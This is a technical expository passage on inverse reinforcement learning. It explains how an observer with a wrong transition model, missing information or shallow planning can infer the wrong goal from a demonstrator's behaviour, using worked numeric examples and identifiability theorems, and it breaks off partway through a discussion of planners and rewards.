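# Inferring goals when the observer's world model or planning ability is weaker than the demonstrator's

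## How goals are inferred from behaviour, and three ways an observer can be weaker

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning for inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a rule for scoring what happens, and a computer searches for behaviour that scores well. In IRL, the computer is given the behaviour and searches for the scoring rule. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to describe, such as driving, and biologists have used it to study animals. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates IRL to revealed preference, the practice in economics of inferring people's preferences from their choices. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans discuss a more ambitious use, in which very capable machines would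 learn human values through IRL.

The demonstrator is the agent whose behaviour is recorded, and the observer is a person or program that tries to infer the goal behind it. The observer compares the demonstrator's moves with the moves each possible goal would call for, relying only on its own understanding of the situation. If the demonstrator knows more about the world or looks further ahead, the observer may mistake a good move for a blunder or for evidence of a goal the demonstrator does not have.

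### From a move to a goal

Suppose a neighbour watches from his window as a woman leaves home each morning, and wonders what her goal is. The main road runs straight to the station. A lane also leads there, but it passes a bakery first.

The state, s, is her situation at any moment (at home, at the bakery, on the platform in time, or on the platform too late). An action, a, is something she can do, such as taking the road or the lane. The transition function, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. Suppose the road gets her to the platform in time with probability 0.9, while the lane always takes her to the bakery, from which she reaches the platform in time with probability 0.5. A reward function, R, represents a goal by assigning a number to what happens. If she wants the train, R is 1 for reaching the platform in time and 0 for everything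 else. If she wants bread, R is 1 for reaching the bakery. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay; here it is 0.9. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

The action value, Q, ties these together. It is the total discounted reward to expect from taking an action now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

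Here the sum is over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available in each. For someone who wants the train, the road is worth 0.9. The lane is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because she reaches the platform one step later and may well miss the train. For someone who wants bread, the lane is worth 1 and the road 0.

In the IRL problem R is unknown. The observer sees the policy, or more often a sample of states and actions, and must find a reward function as close as possible to the one that produced it. That takes an assumption about how goals produce behaviour, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. The simplest such model is that the demonstrator always picks a best action, but then a single slip would rule out the true goal altogether. A popular alternative is the Boltzmann-rational rule:

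P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the observer divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance of being chosen. The demonstrator chooses at random when β = 0 and takes the best action almost every time when β is large.

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each goal. The observer starts with a prior probability for every candidate reward function and multiplies it by the probability of each observed action under that candidate:

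P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Suppose the neighbour starts with even odds on train and bread, and β is 2. Under the rule, the probability that she takes the lane is 0.29 if she wants the train and 0.88 if she wants bread. When the neighbour sees her take the lane, the probability of bread rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.29), or about 0.75. After three such mornings, it is 0.97.

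Every Q in that calculation is the neighbour's estimate. He got the figures 0.9 and 0.5 by planning ahead with his own beliefs about the roads, and the formula doesn't include the woman's beliefs. If a fallen tree blocks the main road and she knows it, the lane is her best way to the train, but watching her take it on three mornings has almost convinced him that she is buying bread.

### Maximum causal entropy, and two readings of randomness

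*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes maximum causal entropy IRL, then the most popular formulation of IRL. The observer chooses features of behaviour, such as minutes walked or loaves bought, and calculates the demonstrator's average total for each. Many policies would produce the same averages, so the method selects the one with the most random choices, on the principle that a description should assume no more order than the data require. Entropy measures randomness, and "causal" means that each choice depends only on what the agent could know at the time. Ordinary entropy over whole histories would also count the randomness of the world, and so would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

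The search for that policy also yields a weight for each feature, and the weighted sum of the features is the inferred reward. An algorithm starts with initial weights, computes the policy they imply, compares that policy's feature totals with the demonstrator's, adjusts the weights and repeats. The resulting policy also has the Boltzmann form, but its "soft" Q replaces the maximum over later actions with a smoothed version, which accounts for the agent's randomness at later steps too. Like the plain Boltzmann rule, it requires a transition function.

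In both rules, noise level and reward size enter only as a product, so *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can treat a demonstrator who is more erratic than expected as one with a scaled-down reward. An observer who misjudges only β, and leaves the scale of the reward open, therefore still gets the order of preferences right. Rescaling the reward does not correct for a wrong transition function.

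Economists derived the same formula from a different assumption. In their models the agent always takes its best option, and its choices look random only because it knows something about the payoffs that the observer does not. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts give identical probabilities for everything an observer can record, so the data can't show whether an agent randomises or has private knowledge. The proof assumes that the private factor is drawn independently at every choice from one particular distribution. Much of what a real expert knows violates this assumption because it persists between choices, such as the knowledge that a road is blocked.

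### The assumption of a shared world model

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, according to LessWrong. In 2000, he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes optimal behaviour and characterises every reward function that would make a given policy optimal. Usually many reward functions would, so the goal remains ambiguous even when the observer understands the world perfectly. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the Bayesian version in 2007, and Ziebart and colleagues developed the maximum entropy methods in 2008 and 2010.

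These methods assumed that the world model was known. Ramachandran and Amir define the task as learning the reward "given the dynamics of the system". As Steinhardt and Evans point out, this assumption is reasonable when an expert parks a car, since a simulator can supply the transitions. It fails for online videos or history books, where nobody has a transition function and the record does not separate states from actions.

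The assumption has two parts that are easy to confuse. The first is that the demonstrator's beliefs match the world. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that economists call this rational expectations and warn that even "model-free" algorithms, which never specify a transition function, rely on it. The second is that the observer's model also matches the world. A weaker observer violates the second part even when the demonstrator satisfies the first.

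*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) drops the assumption of a shared model. It jointly estimates the demonstrator's reward, the transition function the demonstrator believes in and the real transition function, treating each as a separate unknown. Herman and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how well IRL withstands a wrong transition model, although Ramachandran and Amir had raised the problem nine years before. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) later reported that none of the three standard behavioural models (optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy) is robust to a wrong transition model. Limits on planning have received even less attention. Rawat and Rust found relatively little work on inferring the rewards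 of agents who plan imperfectly, and in that work the limited planner is the demonstrator.

### Three ways to be weaker

An observer with a wrong transition function sees the state correctly but mispredicts what an action will do in it. In a simple case from Steinhardt and Evans, an observer who wrongly believes that an agent could have taken some action may conclude that the agent strongly values not taking it. The observer and demonstrator may also have different bodies. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation methods, notes that a robot's motors may be unable to reproduce the movement of a human arm, so a robot that judges the human by its own transition function will misjudge what the human could have done.

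The right data can fix this weakness. More demonstrations would help little because, as Herman and colleagues observe, experts mostly show desired behaviour in desired states. The woman never walks up to the fallen tree, so the record of her walks doesn't show it. The neighbour would learn more by trying the main road himself. Faster planning would not help him, because he would only plan more exactly from a map that is wrong.

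A different weakness is missing information, where the demonstrator acts on part of the state that the observer cannot see. The neighbour's transition function is wrong if the tree lies there all month, but he lacks information if the road floods on some days and the woman gets a message each morning. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and Treatment B to the rest. If the hospital's data omit blood pressure, conventional IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions are poor. Data on a thousand more patients would only estimate that fraction more precisely. Recording blood pressure would resolve the question, so the remedy is better sensors or fuller records. Until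 then, Benac and colleagues argue, whether to conclude that some doctors err or that they saw something missing from the data depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors more.

With this weakness, the observer sees the demonstrator take different actions in the same recorded state, so no single action for that state can match them all. The other two weaknesses need not produce this pattern, because a demonstrator with a better world model or a longer planning horizon may act consistently and still look odd to the observer.

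The remaining weakness is shallower planning. An observer with planning depth k starts with every Q at zero and applies the Q equation k times, which counts only rewards up to k steps away. At depth 1, the neighbour gives the lane no value as a way to the train, because the platform is two steps away. Chess shows this weakness almost in isolation, because anyone can learn the rules and see the whole board, and the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Yet Rawat and Rust note that programs trained by playing against themselves now surpass the best human players. A spectator can know the rules and see every piece but still be unable to follow such a program's move.

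More computation could in principle close that gap, but the amount needed can be very large. Each application of the equation takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A situation described by six quantities with ten levels each has a million states, so with ten actions, one pass takes on the order of ten trillion operations. When γ is close to 1, the calculation needs many passes, and IRL has to repeat the whole calculation for each candidate reward. Neural networks make large problems workable by approximating Q, though Rawat and Rust know of no proof that they avoid the underlying growth in computation.

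A shallow observer may also get little warning that it has inferred the wrong goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the actions correctly, and may do better than one that accounts for the plan but gets a few details wrong.

### Four explanations of a surprising move

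When a demonstrator does something the observer did not expect, four explanations are open. For the woman in the lane they are:

- an unusual preference: she wants bread and does not much care about the train;
- an error: she wants the train and took the wrong turning;
- a fact about the world that the observer lacks: a tree blocks the main road;
- a plan that the observer cannot follow: the lane brings her out beside the rear carriage, and from there she can make a tight connection two changes later, which the neighbour could have worked out from the timetable but did not.

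An observer can explain surprising behaviour in four ways. The demonstrator may have a different preference, which changes the reward R, or may have made an error, which appears as noise controlled by β. The demonstrator may also know something the observer doesn't about the transition function T or an unseen part of the state, or may be following a plan that extends beyond the depth to which the observer computed Q. Standard IRL fixes T and the planning method before any behaviour is observed, and fits only R, and sometimes β, to the data, so every surprise is attributed to a preference or an error.

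Steinhardt and Evans ran a small case in which the model had to infer both how much Alice cares about a task and how noisy her choices are. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After she has waited six days, the model is very confident that she does not care about the task. When she finally does it, the estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it began, because the model now attributes the whole sequence to noise. Alice was a procrastinator, and a model that allowed for procrastination never became confident that she did not care. If she had instead waited for a good reason that the observer could not see, her recorded behaviour would have been the same, and the simpler model would have reached the same conclusions at both points.

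Letting the transition function vary as well can account for a missing fact, but it makes the reward harder to identify. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates reward and believed dynamics together, and shows that without some prior constraint, an observer cannot tell from the data whether the reward is high or the demonstrator is falsely optimistic about where an action leads.

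## Why a competent move can look like an odd preference or a mistake

An observer can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still infer the wrong goal if its map is wrong or it plans too little. Two small examples show how.

### A closed bridge

A traveller can reach a town in 3 steps over a bridge or in 7 steps along a river path. The bridge is closed. She knows this and takes the path, but the observer believes the bridge is open. Each step costs 1, β is 1, and there is no discounting. If she only wants to arrive, the observer values the bridge at −3 and the path at −7, and the Boltzmann-rational rule gives

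P(path) = e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁷ + e⁻³) = 1 / (1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.018

Perhaps she likes the river scenery instead, and it is worth 6 to her. The path is then worth −7 + 6 = −1, still against −3 for the bridge, and its probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Suppose the observer gives this taste a prior probability of only 5 per cent. After one trip, the probability is

0.05 × 0.88 / (0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.018) ≈ 0.72

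A second trip raises it to 99 per cent. But the observer considered only two explanations, and under both, a person who just wants to arrive has no reason to take the path.

Now suppose the observer assigns a 5 per cent prior probability to the bridge being closed, regardless of the demonstrator's goal. If the bridge is closed, the path is the only way to town, so a demonstrator going there takes it with probability 1.

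| Goal | Bridge | Prior | Probability of the path | After one trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | Open | 0.9025 | 0.018 | 0.15 |
| Arrive and enjoy the scenery | Open | 0.0475 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Arrive | Closed | 0.0475 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Arrive and enjoy the scenery | Closed | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.02 |

The probability of a taste for scenery drops from 72 to about 41 per cent, and the true explanation, a closure, becomes the most likely single one. These figures depend a good deal on how much the observer doubts its map. With a 1 per cent prior on closure, the probability of a taste for scenery would still be 63 per cent.

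Observing more trips helps a little. At β = 1, a lover of scenery would cross an open bridge about one time in eight, so each river walk makes the scenery explanation less likely, and after ten walks without a crossing its probability is down to 25 per cent. But this relies on the observer knowing β. If β could be much larger, a lover of scenery would almost never cross either, and the trips could not distinguish her from someone facing a closed bridge.

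### Blaming the traveller's rationality

Many observers estimate β from behaviour. Suppose this one is certain that the traveller only wants to arrive and that the bridge is open, and it adjusts β to fit ten trips, all by the path. The probability of those trips is

[1 / (1 + e^(4β))]¹⁰

This falls as β rises, so the best nonnegative value is β = 0, at which each route has probability one half. The observer concludes that she picks her route at random. That explains her behavior poorly, since random choice would produce her ten identical choices with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. But at β = 1 the probability is about 4 in a billion billion, so randomness is a much better fit.

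*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) examines how quickly an observer can reach this conclusion with 90 per cent confidence when β is either 0 or 1. In the bridge example, an observer that starts from even odds needs one trip, while one that gives randomness a prior of 5 per cent needs two.

A wrong β usually only rescales the reward, but here it scales the reward to zero. At β = 0 every goal predicts the same 50/50 choice, so an observer that fits β and the goal together can learn nothing about the goal from purposeful behaviour.

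*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) includes a real version of the closed bridge, with a coffee spill as the obstacle. The researchers recorded 16 people walking in three set-ups, one with a spill that was missing from the robot's map. The robot expected people to walk straight to a known goal, so those who stepped around the spill looked less rational. The researchers then replayed the walks to a simulated quadcopter. Near the spill, the version that kept re-estimating β almost always stayed at a safe distance from the walker, and it finished sooner than versions with β fixed at 0.05 or 10.

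Fisac and colleagues treat β as "model confidence", a measure of how well the robot's model explains what it sees, rather than of how rational the walker is. This reading seems right for the bridge too. Robot navigation still uses the method. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) infers β jointly with a person's destination and mentions both readings. A robot that only has to avoid collisions can respond to low confidence by keeping its distance, but an observer that wants to know the goal still has to find out about the spill.

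### A sacrifice that pays later

In the other example, the observer has the right map. The demonstrator makes a move that loses 3 now and gains 9 several moves later, instead of one that gains 1 immediately. A chess player who sacrifices a piece for a later attack does something similar. Again, β is 1 and there is no discounting.

A deep observer, which plans far enough ahead to see the return, values the sacrifice at −3 + 9 = 6 and the alternative at 1, so it gives the sacrifice a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.993. A shallow observer, which stops planning before the return, values the sacrifice at −3. That is 4 less than the alternative, the same difference as for the bridge, so the probability is again 0.018.

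Suppose both observers give a 5 per cent prior to the demonstrator having an odd taste for giving things up, which makes each sacrifice worth an extra 6 to it. The shallow observer then calculates that, with this taste, the sacrifice is worth 3 and the alternative 1, so the demonstrator would choose the sacrifice with probability 0.88. After seeing the move, its belief in the odd taste rises to 72 per cent. The deep observer's belief stays at 5 per cent because it considered the move almost certain with or without the taste.

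The shallow observer's figures match those for the bridge line by line. An observer couldn't tell from them whether it is missing a fact or failing to look far enough ahead, although the two problems have different remedies.

More demonstrations make the shallow observer more confident in the wrong goal. Each similar sacrifice multiplies the odds that the demonstrator has the odd taste by 0.88 / 0.018, or about 49, so after three of them the observer is 99.98 per cent sure. The observer derives that factor from its own action values, and seeing more sacrifices does not change how it computes them. A large sample removes the error due to chance, and the observer then settles on the candidate goal that comes closest to predicting the behaviour, which may not be the true goal if the observer's planning is wrong.

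More computation changes the action values. Once the observer plans far enough to include the return of 9, the factor falls from 49 to about 1.007. It can then re-evaluate the same three demonstrations, which brings its estimate back to roughly 5 per cent. Planning deeper makes no difference until the plan reaches that return, so the improvement comes all at once.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested observers whose planning was incomplete. One task was a maze of doors and keys with three gems as possible goals, and the other was a simulated attack on computer servers with 20 possible goals and about 10³⁰ states. A Bayesian IRL observer that spread its planning evenly over 250,000 states did no better than chance, giving the true goal a probability of 0.33 in the maze and 0.05 in the attack, both a quarter and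 three quarters of the way through the demonstrations.

A comparison observer planned over only 10,000 states, but favoured those the demonstrator visited. In the server attack, the probability it gave the true goal rose from 0.09 to 0.53 between the same two points, and by halfway it ranked the true goal first every time. In the maze, that probability rose only from 0.37 to 0.42. The observer had to see the whole demonstration before planning, so it serves as a benchmark and could not follow an agent live. Still, the server results suggest that the choice of states an observer plans over can matter more than their number.

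These observers were undecided, whereas the one watching the sacrifice was confidently wrong. In the maze and the server attack, the reward comes only at the end, so a planner that doesn't look that far ahead rates all moves equally. A sacrifice brings an immediate loss that even a shallow planner can detect.

The demonstrator needs to plan for only one goal, but as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, a standard IRL observer needs to plan for every candidate goal. Inferring a good planner's goal this way can therefore take more computation than the demonstrator's own planning.

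### Actions, information and plans

Steinhardt and Evans sort such errors by whether the observer has misunderstood the agent's actions, information or long-term plans. The bridge example involves both actions and information, because the observer thinks the traveller can take an action that she can't, and she knows why she can't.

Besides judging which actions were possible, an observer working from video must decide what counts as an action. Suppose someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex. Labeling the blow as a choice assumes that it reflects the pilot's values, and IRL cannot check this assumption because its data don't include the mental process behind the blow.

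An observer can underestimate or overestimate what an agent knows. If the agent knows more than the observer assumes, a good plan looks irrational, as when doctors act on blood pressure readings that the database leaves out. If the agent knows less, the observer may think it doesn't care about something it simply failed to get. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who goes to a café without knowing it has closed. An observer who assumes the person knew may infer that they like walking. The traveller at the bridge was also thought to enjoy the walk, but in her case because she knew more than her observer assumed.

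Incomplete records make long-term plans hard to infer. Internet services have brief records of many people, and two people who act differently may have different plans or be at different stages of the same one. Even a long record can have systematic gaps. For example, it may show a student reading course notes online every night but omit the exam. An observer that plans well can still misread such records. A fuller record would help in these cases, but it would not help the shallow observer understand the sacrifice.

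A single detour can have many explanations. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers a woman who takes a longer route to a vegetarian café because the short one passes a doughnut shop where she would give in to temptation. The same detour could also mean that she was heading for a noodle shop on the longer route without knowing it was closed, or that she likes long walks. In an experiment with 120 people, those who saw the detour rated avoiding temptation as the best explanation. They had been told that she knew the area and had already seen her choose the café twice, so they had other evidence about her goal.

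*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities, gives six possible explanations for a driver avoiding a toll road: the price, a school deadline, lack of access to a vehicle, incomplete information, a gap in the GPS record, or congestion. A sufficiently flexible reward function can account for the avoidance in all six cases. The review therefore argues for putting road connections and legal prohibitions in the model of the environment, not in the reward, so that a closed bridge is not misread as a strong dislike of bridges.

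### Predicting behaviour and recovering goals

A flexible reward can absorb so much because it can make up exactly for the observer's mistakes. Let Q* stand for the demonstrator's true action values. An observer with planning depth 1 can simply set its reward to R̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a), and it will predict every choice with the right probability. One with a wrong transition function T̂ can choose

R̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) × max Q*(s′, a′)

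Substituting this reward into the Q equation with T̂ gives Q* again. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, a perfect fit is no evidence that the observer has the right world model or plans far enough ahead.

The inferred reward R̂ can give wrong predictions when the world changes. Q* combines what the demonstrator wants with how the world worked during the observation, but the observer treats both as preference in R̂. When the bridge reopens, the traveller will cross it 98 per cent of the time at β = 1, while the observer who attributed her route to scenery expects her to cross it 12 per cent of the time. An assistant that planned her trips from that reward would keep sending her along the river. The shallow observer of the sacrifice makes a similar error when giving up 3 brings nothing back. It expects the demonstrator to make the sacrifice 88 per cent of the time,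 but the demonstrator would do so only 2 per cent of the time.

Another case is a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. Steinhardt and Evans note that a model in which the person enjoys boredom will predict that they continue the task even after a shortcut to the goal opens up.

In *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, MacGlashan and Littman fitted rewards at several planning depths to the same four demonstrations on a 30-by-30 grid with a goal and coloured obstacles. They then started the program from two new places and, in a third test, moved the goal. With no planning ahead, the program never reached the goal. At depth 1 it always reached the goal but hit two, three and two obstacles in the three tests. At depth 6 it hit two, one and one, and at depth 45 it hit none. The comparison is small, and the versions differed in more than depth, because the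 shallower ones also received features measuring the distance to each kind of cell, while the deepest used only the cell types. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the algebra. At depth 6, the learned reward sloped smoothly towards the goal, much like the true value function, although the true reward had no such slope.

However, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that an observer with few demonstrations often does better with a shorter planning horizon than the expert's. Their bound on the observer's loss has two parts. The first comes from estimating the reward from limited data and grows with the horizon, because a longer horizon allows more distinct policies and so more overfitting. The second comes from planning over too short a horizon and vanishes when the observer's horizon matches the expert's. An intermediate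 horizon can therefore be best, and experiments on four tasks supported this.

The result concerns how well the learned policy performs under the true reward in an unchanged world. It does not show that the short-horizon reward better describes what the expert wants. The advantage also shrinks as data accumulate, because the estimation part of the bound falls with the square root of the number of observations. The result is still useful to an engineer who wants a robot to copy a task under fixed conditions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that a reward used for imitation need not match the expert's actual intentions as long as it improves the imitation.

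Tran and colleagues warn that a reward that reproduces drivers' current routes may not support predictions about how they will respond to a new toll or a road closure. They found little evidence from actual interventions.

Reopening the bridge would largely settle the question for the traveller. Steinhardt and Evans describe a harder case, in which Bob, a long-term smoker, would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm. A model in which Bob values smoking would correctly predict his behaviour across a wide range of situations, including many that never occur. They argue that standard IRL would not find his true values even with unlimited data on his behaviour in such situations. People who doubt that Bob values smoking rely on what they know about addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans see no easy way to write that knowledge into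 a model.

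## The view that the goal cannot be recovered without the right model

The example of Bob the smoker illustrates a more general worry that if the observer is wrong about how a goal led to behaviour, watching more behaviour may never correct the mistake. The best support for this view is mathematical. Even an observer with a perfect model cannot determine the goal completely. This ambiguity is harmless while the world stays the same, but it can lead to a serious error if the observer's transition function is even slightly wrong.

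### What stays open when the model is right

Very different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour. One way to construct them is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and loses it on leaving. If γ = 0.9 and the bakery has a potential of 10 while every other state has 0, the woman who wants the train gets 9 for reaching the bakery and loses 10 when she leaves. The lane is worth 9 + 0.9 × (−10 + 0.5) = 0.45, as before, and the road is still worth 0.9. Taken literally, this reward describes someone who loves arriving at the bakery and hates leaving it, but she would behave exactly like someone who only wants the train.

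This method works for any potentials because the bonuses and penalties over a whole journey cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and her actions can't change that term.

The other construction, S′-redistribution, changes how an action's reward is divided among the possible next states but keeps its expected value the same:

Σ T(s′ | s, a) × R′(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × R(s, a, s′)

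Suppose a gamble leads to state A or state B with probability 0.5 each. Its expected value is 0 if both states have a reward of 0, and also if A has a reward of +10 and B has a reward of −10. An agent that doesn't care which state it reaches will therefore behave just like one that strongly prefers A to B.

Redistribution can also assign any reward to a transition that never happens. While the bridge is closed, the traveller never crosses it, so how she feels about crossing does not affect her route. Even an observer who knows the bridge is closed cannot tell whether she would happily use it or is terrified of it.

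Skalse and Abate prove that if an observer knows the transition function, the discount factor and the noise level, the policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy demonstrator determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The reward functions that remain possible all rank policies in the same order, so the observer can use any of them in the environment where the reward was learned.

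A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals less than a Boltzmann-rational one. If it always picks the first of three actions, the observer learns that this action is best but not which of the other two is better. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would reveal that too, because when it made mistakes it would choose the better of the two more often.

### When the probabilities change

Now suppose the gamble leads to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. If A and B both have reward 0, the gamble is still worth 0, but if their rewards are +10 and −10, it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If a safe alternative is worth 1, the indifferent agent should still play safe, while the agent that prefers A should now gamble.

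A smaller change in the probabilities has the same effect if the rewards are larger:

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Value at 0.5 and 0.5 | Value at 0.501 and 0.499 | Value at 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +10 | −10 | 0 | +0.02 | +2 |
| −10 | +10 | 0 | −0.02 | −2 |
| +1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | +2 | +200 |
| +10,000 | −10,000 | 0 | +20 | +2,000 |

In general, if the gamble pays +M for A and −M otherwise, it is worth 2δM when the probability of A is 0.5 + δ. For any positive δ, a large enough M makes this value as large as you like, and swapping the rewards makes it equally negative. An observer who watched only the 50/50 gamble has no evidence about M or its sign.

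Skalse and Abate turn this into a general theorem. Write f₁ for a behavioural model that uses the transition function T₁, so that f₁(R) is the policy it predicts for the reward R. If S′-redistribution under T₁ never changes f₁(R), and T₂ differs from T₁ in even one state, then there are rewards R and R′ with

f₁(R) = f₁(R′), but different optimal policies under T₂

All three standard behavioural models meet this condition. An observer using any of them cannot guarantee that a reward learned under T₁ will lead to the right behaviour under T₂, even if it knew T₁ perfectly.

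A stronger version measures how far apart the candidate rewards can be. Skalse and Abate define a distance between reward functions that is 0 when they rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. This distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from pursuing one reward when the other is the true goal. For any behaviour observed under T₁, the rewards that explain it include pairs whose distance under T₂ is arbitrarily close to 1.

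They illustrate this with a walker on a grid whose edges wrap around. On slippery ground, a step to the right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward function might give 1 for each of these three moves. Another might give −1 for a move straight right and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1. If both give leftward moves the same rewards with the signs reversed, and give 0 for moves straight up or down, they produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On dry ground, where every step goes where the walker intends, the walker goes right under the first reward function and left under the second.

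### When the observer has the wrong transition function

In those examples the observer understood the world until it changed, but a weaker observer has the wrong model from the start. Suppose the true probabilities of A and B are 0.6 and 0.4, and the demonstrator's rewards for them are +10 and −10. The gamble is worth 2 to the demonstrator, so it usually chooses the gamble over the safe action. The observer believes the probabilities are equal. Even if it knows that the safe action is worth 1, it can explain the behaviour with any pair of rewards that averages 2, so it could assign 2 + M to A and 2 − M to B for any M.

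Every such pair fits the data equally well, but under the true probabilities it makes the gamble worth 2 + 0.2M. An observer that picks M = 0 gets the right value by luck. With M = −20, the rewards are −18 and +22 and the gamble is worth −2, so the observer has inferred a goal for which the demonstrator's favourite action is a bad one.

To say when an error of this kind is tolerable, Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define robustness. Let f be the model the observer assumes and g the process that really produced the behaviour. Call two rewards equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. Then f is robust to misspecification with g if:

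1. rewards that f maps to the same policy are equivalent, so the observer would succeed if its model were right;
2. f and g really are different;
3. f can produce every policy that g can, so the observer never sees behaviour its model rules out;
4. whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the inferred reward R₁ is equivalent to the true reward R₂.

The definition describes an observer with unlimited data, so collecting more demonstrations cannot repair a failure.

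Skalse and Abate prove that if T₁ ≠ T₂, then f₁ is not robust to misspecification with f₂, whichever transition function T₃ determines which rewards are equivalent. This follows from the result about changing worlds. If T₃ differs from T₁, the observer's model predicts the same behaviour for some rewards that are not equivalent under T₃. If T₃ equals T₁, it must differ from T₂, so the demonstrator behaves identically for some rewards that are not equivalent under T₃.

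The result also covers any other policy that can be computed from the optimal action values Q*, because redistribution does not change Q*. A more realistic model of how people err when choosing between actions will therefore not help an observer that has the wrong world model. Skalse and Abate show that a wrong β, which may even vary with the goal, is the only kind of error the standard Boltzmann-rational model can contain while still ranking all policies correctly.

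A nearly correct transition function does not guarantee a nearly correct goal. When the distance between rewards is measured from 0 to 1, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, however close T₁ and T₂ are. This is because two true goals almost 1 apart can produce the same behaviour, and a single inferred reward cannot be closer than about 0.5 to both. A distance of 0.5 is large. On the measure Skalse and Abate use, it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards, where 180 degrees means they are opposites. Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can have large effects.

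### Discounting and shallow planning

Potential shaping causes a similar problem when the observer uses the wrong discount factor. The bakery bonus of 9 and charge of 10 cancel only if γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.8, the lane is worth 9 + 0.8 × (−10 + 0.5) = 1.4, which is more than the road is worth. Skalse and Abate prove the same two negative results for discount factors as for transition functions, except in worlds where no action affects what happens next.

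These theorems do not cover an observer who stops planning after k steps, but the algebra is similar. After k steps, the bonuses and charges add up to γᵏ × Φ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀), which depends on the state where planning stops. At depth 1, the lane is worth 9 and the road 0.9. The same reward can therefore lead a deep planner to the station and a shallow planner to the bakery.

Shaping can also help a shallow planner. If the potential of each state is the most reward the agent can expect from there, the shaped reward for an action already includes its long-term consequences, and a planner that looks one step ahead will choose well. This is probably why the depth-6 reward in MacGlashan and Littman's grid increased towards the goal.

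### Any goal fits some planner

In the cases so far, the observer knew how the demonstrator plans but was wrong about the world, the discount factor or the planning depth. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows nothing about how the demonstrator plans. They define a planner, p, as any rule that turns a reward function, R, into a policy. The observer sees only the policy π and must find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

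Consider a chess program that has just given up its queen. Several pairs fit all of its play:

- it wants to win and plays well;
- it wants to make exactly the moves it makes, with a reward of 1 for each of them and 0 for any other;
- it wants nothing, and its planner returns these moves whatever the reward;
- it wants to lose, and always picks the move that is worst for that goal.

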